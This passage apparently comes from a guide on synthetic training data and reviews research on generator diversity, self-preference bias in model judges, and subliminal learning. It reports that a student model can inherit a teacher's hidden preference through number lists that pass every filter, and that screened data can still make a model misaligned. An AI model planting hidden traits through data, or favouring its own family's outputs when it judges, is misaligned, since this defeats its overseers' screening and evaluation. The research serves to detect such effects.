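Using several generators makes the data more varied, but less so than using human writing. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, started with Dolly's questions and human answers. For one version of the dataset, a Llama 3.1 model wrote all the new answers. For another, four models from different families shared the work. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version and on the human answers:

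| Source of the training answers | Perplexity of the new model's text | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 0.258 |
| One small generator | 1.26 | 0.193 |
| Four small generators | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| People | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Training on one generator's answers made the new model's text slightly more predictable, as measured by perplexity under the original Llama model, while training on four generators' answers made it slightly less predictable. The model trained on four generators' answers also predicted human text better than the one trained on a single generator's.

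To measure self-preference, each model compared news summaries by Llama with summaries by other models and by people. A score of zero means no preference either way. The drop to about zero after training on human answers may not be an improvement. That model gave every source's summaries close to a 50% chance of winning, as would a judge that could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones.

Mixing sources did not always make the model safer. With small generators, single-source answers led to more responses that were both harmful and well written. For the 70B model, mixing sources made such responses more common as the generators got larger. Llama 3.1 70B judged both harmfulness and quality, so the evaluator was related to the models it was testing.

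The four generators also differed in style and safety training, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of variety. It covered only one family of trained models. Still, a project that can run several generators has some reason to do so, especially if it cannot get human answers.

### What a critic cannot see in the text

A critic that reads one example at a time cannot detect that thousands of answers use the same few phrases. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, vocabulary grew more slowly in the models' text than in human text as the amount of text increased. Each answer could look normal on its own, so developers have to measure variety across the whole dataset.

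Other properties may leave no sign a reader would recognise. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

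Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could pick up its teacher's preference for cats by training on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. A critic could read every list without finding a mention of cats. The effect generally required the teacher and student to share a base model. A project meets this condition when it fine-tunes a base model on the output of that model's chat version, as Magpie did with Llama 3 8B.

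However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. The effect was strongest when the addition was of moderate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not find it with Llama 3.1. It has been reliable in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI has not published how that service trains models.

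Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, which is another reason, besides subliminal learning, to doubt that screening is enough.

### Breaking the circle

The simplest remedy is to use an evaluator from a family that neither generated nor filtered the data. In Awuni and colleagues' study, including a judge related to one of the competitors changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced between families. But the GPT-4o and Llama result in the leakage experiment suggests that unrelated models can favour similar outputs. To check whether a second critic adds anything, a team can run both critics on a labelled sample and see whether they accept the same bad examples.

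Human labels can either replace a related evaluator or correct its scores. Li and colleagues collected human-judged pairs of answers in which one answer came from a student model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna. When GPT-4 judged the pairs, its error rate in the student's favour was 17.8 points higher than its error rate against the student. The gap was 18.3 points with a different prompt and 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason first. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of labelled examples cut the gap to 7.3.

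Human evaluation can also be unreliable. Awuni and colleagues hired three people with graduate training in language technology and excluded one for unreliable labels. The other two agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. People also tend to prefer long answers, so a human panel might have favored the wordier model in the worked example. Comparing only answers of similar length would have brought that model's win rate back to 50%.

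Programs that check maths, code or formatting don't favour a model family's style, so they avoid this bias wherever they can replace a model. Tests with known answers, like those in SOS-Bench, do the same for factual knowledge. A project that trains a general assistant will still need people or a model for part of its evaluation. If only the model-graded scores improve, a likely explanation is a stylistic bias shared by the grader and the models that generated and filtered the data.

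For traits that the text does not reveal, a project can choose a generator with a different base model from the student's and test the trained student's behaviour. It should run those tests under more than one system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained one student on number lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the system prompt matched the one used in training. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for the model before fine-tuning.
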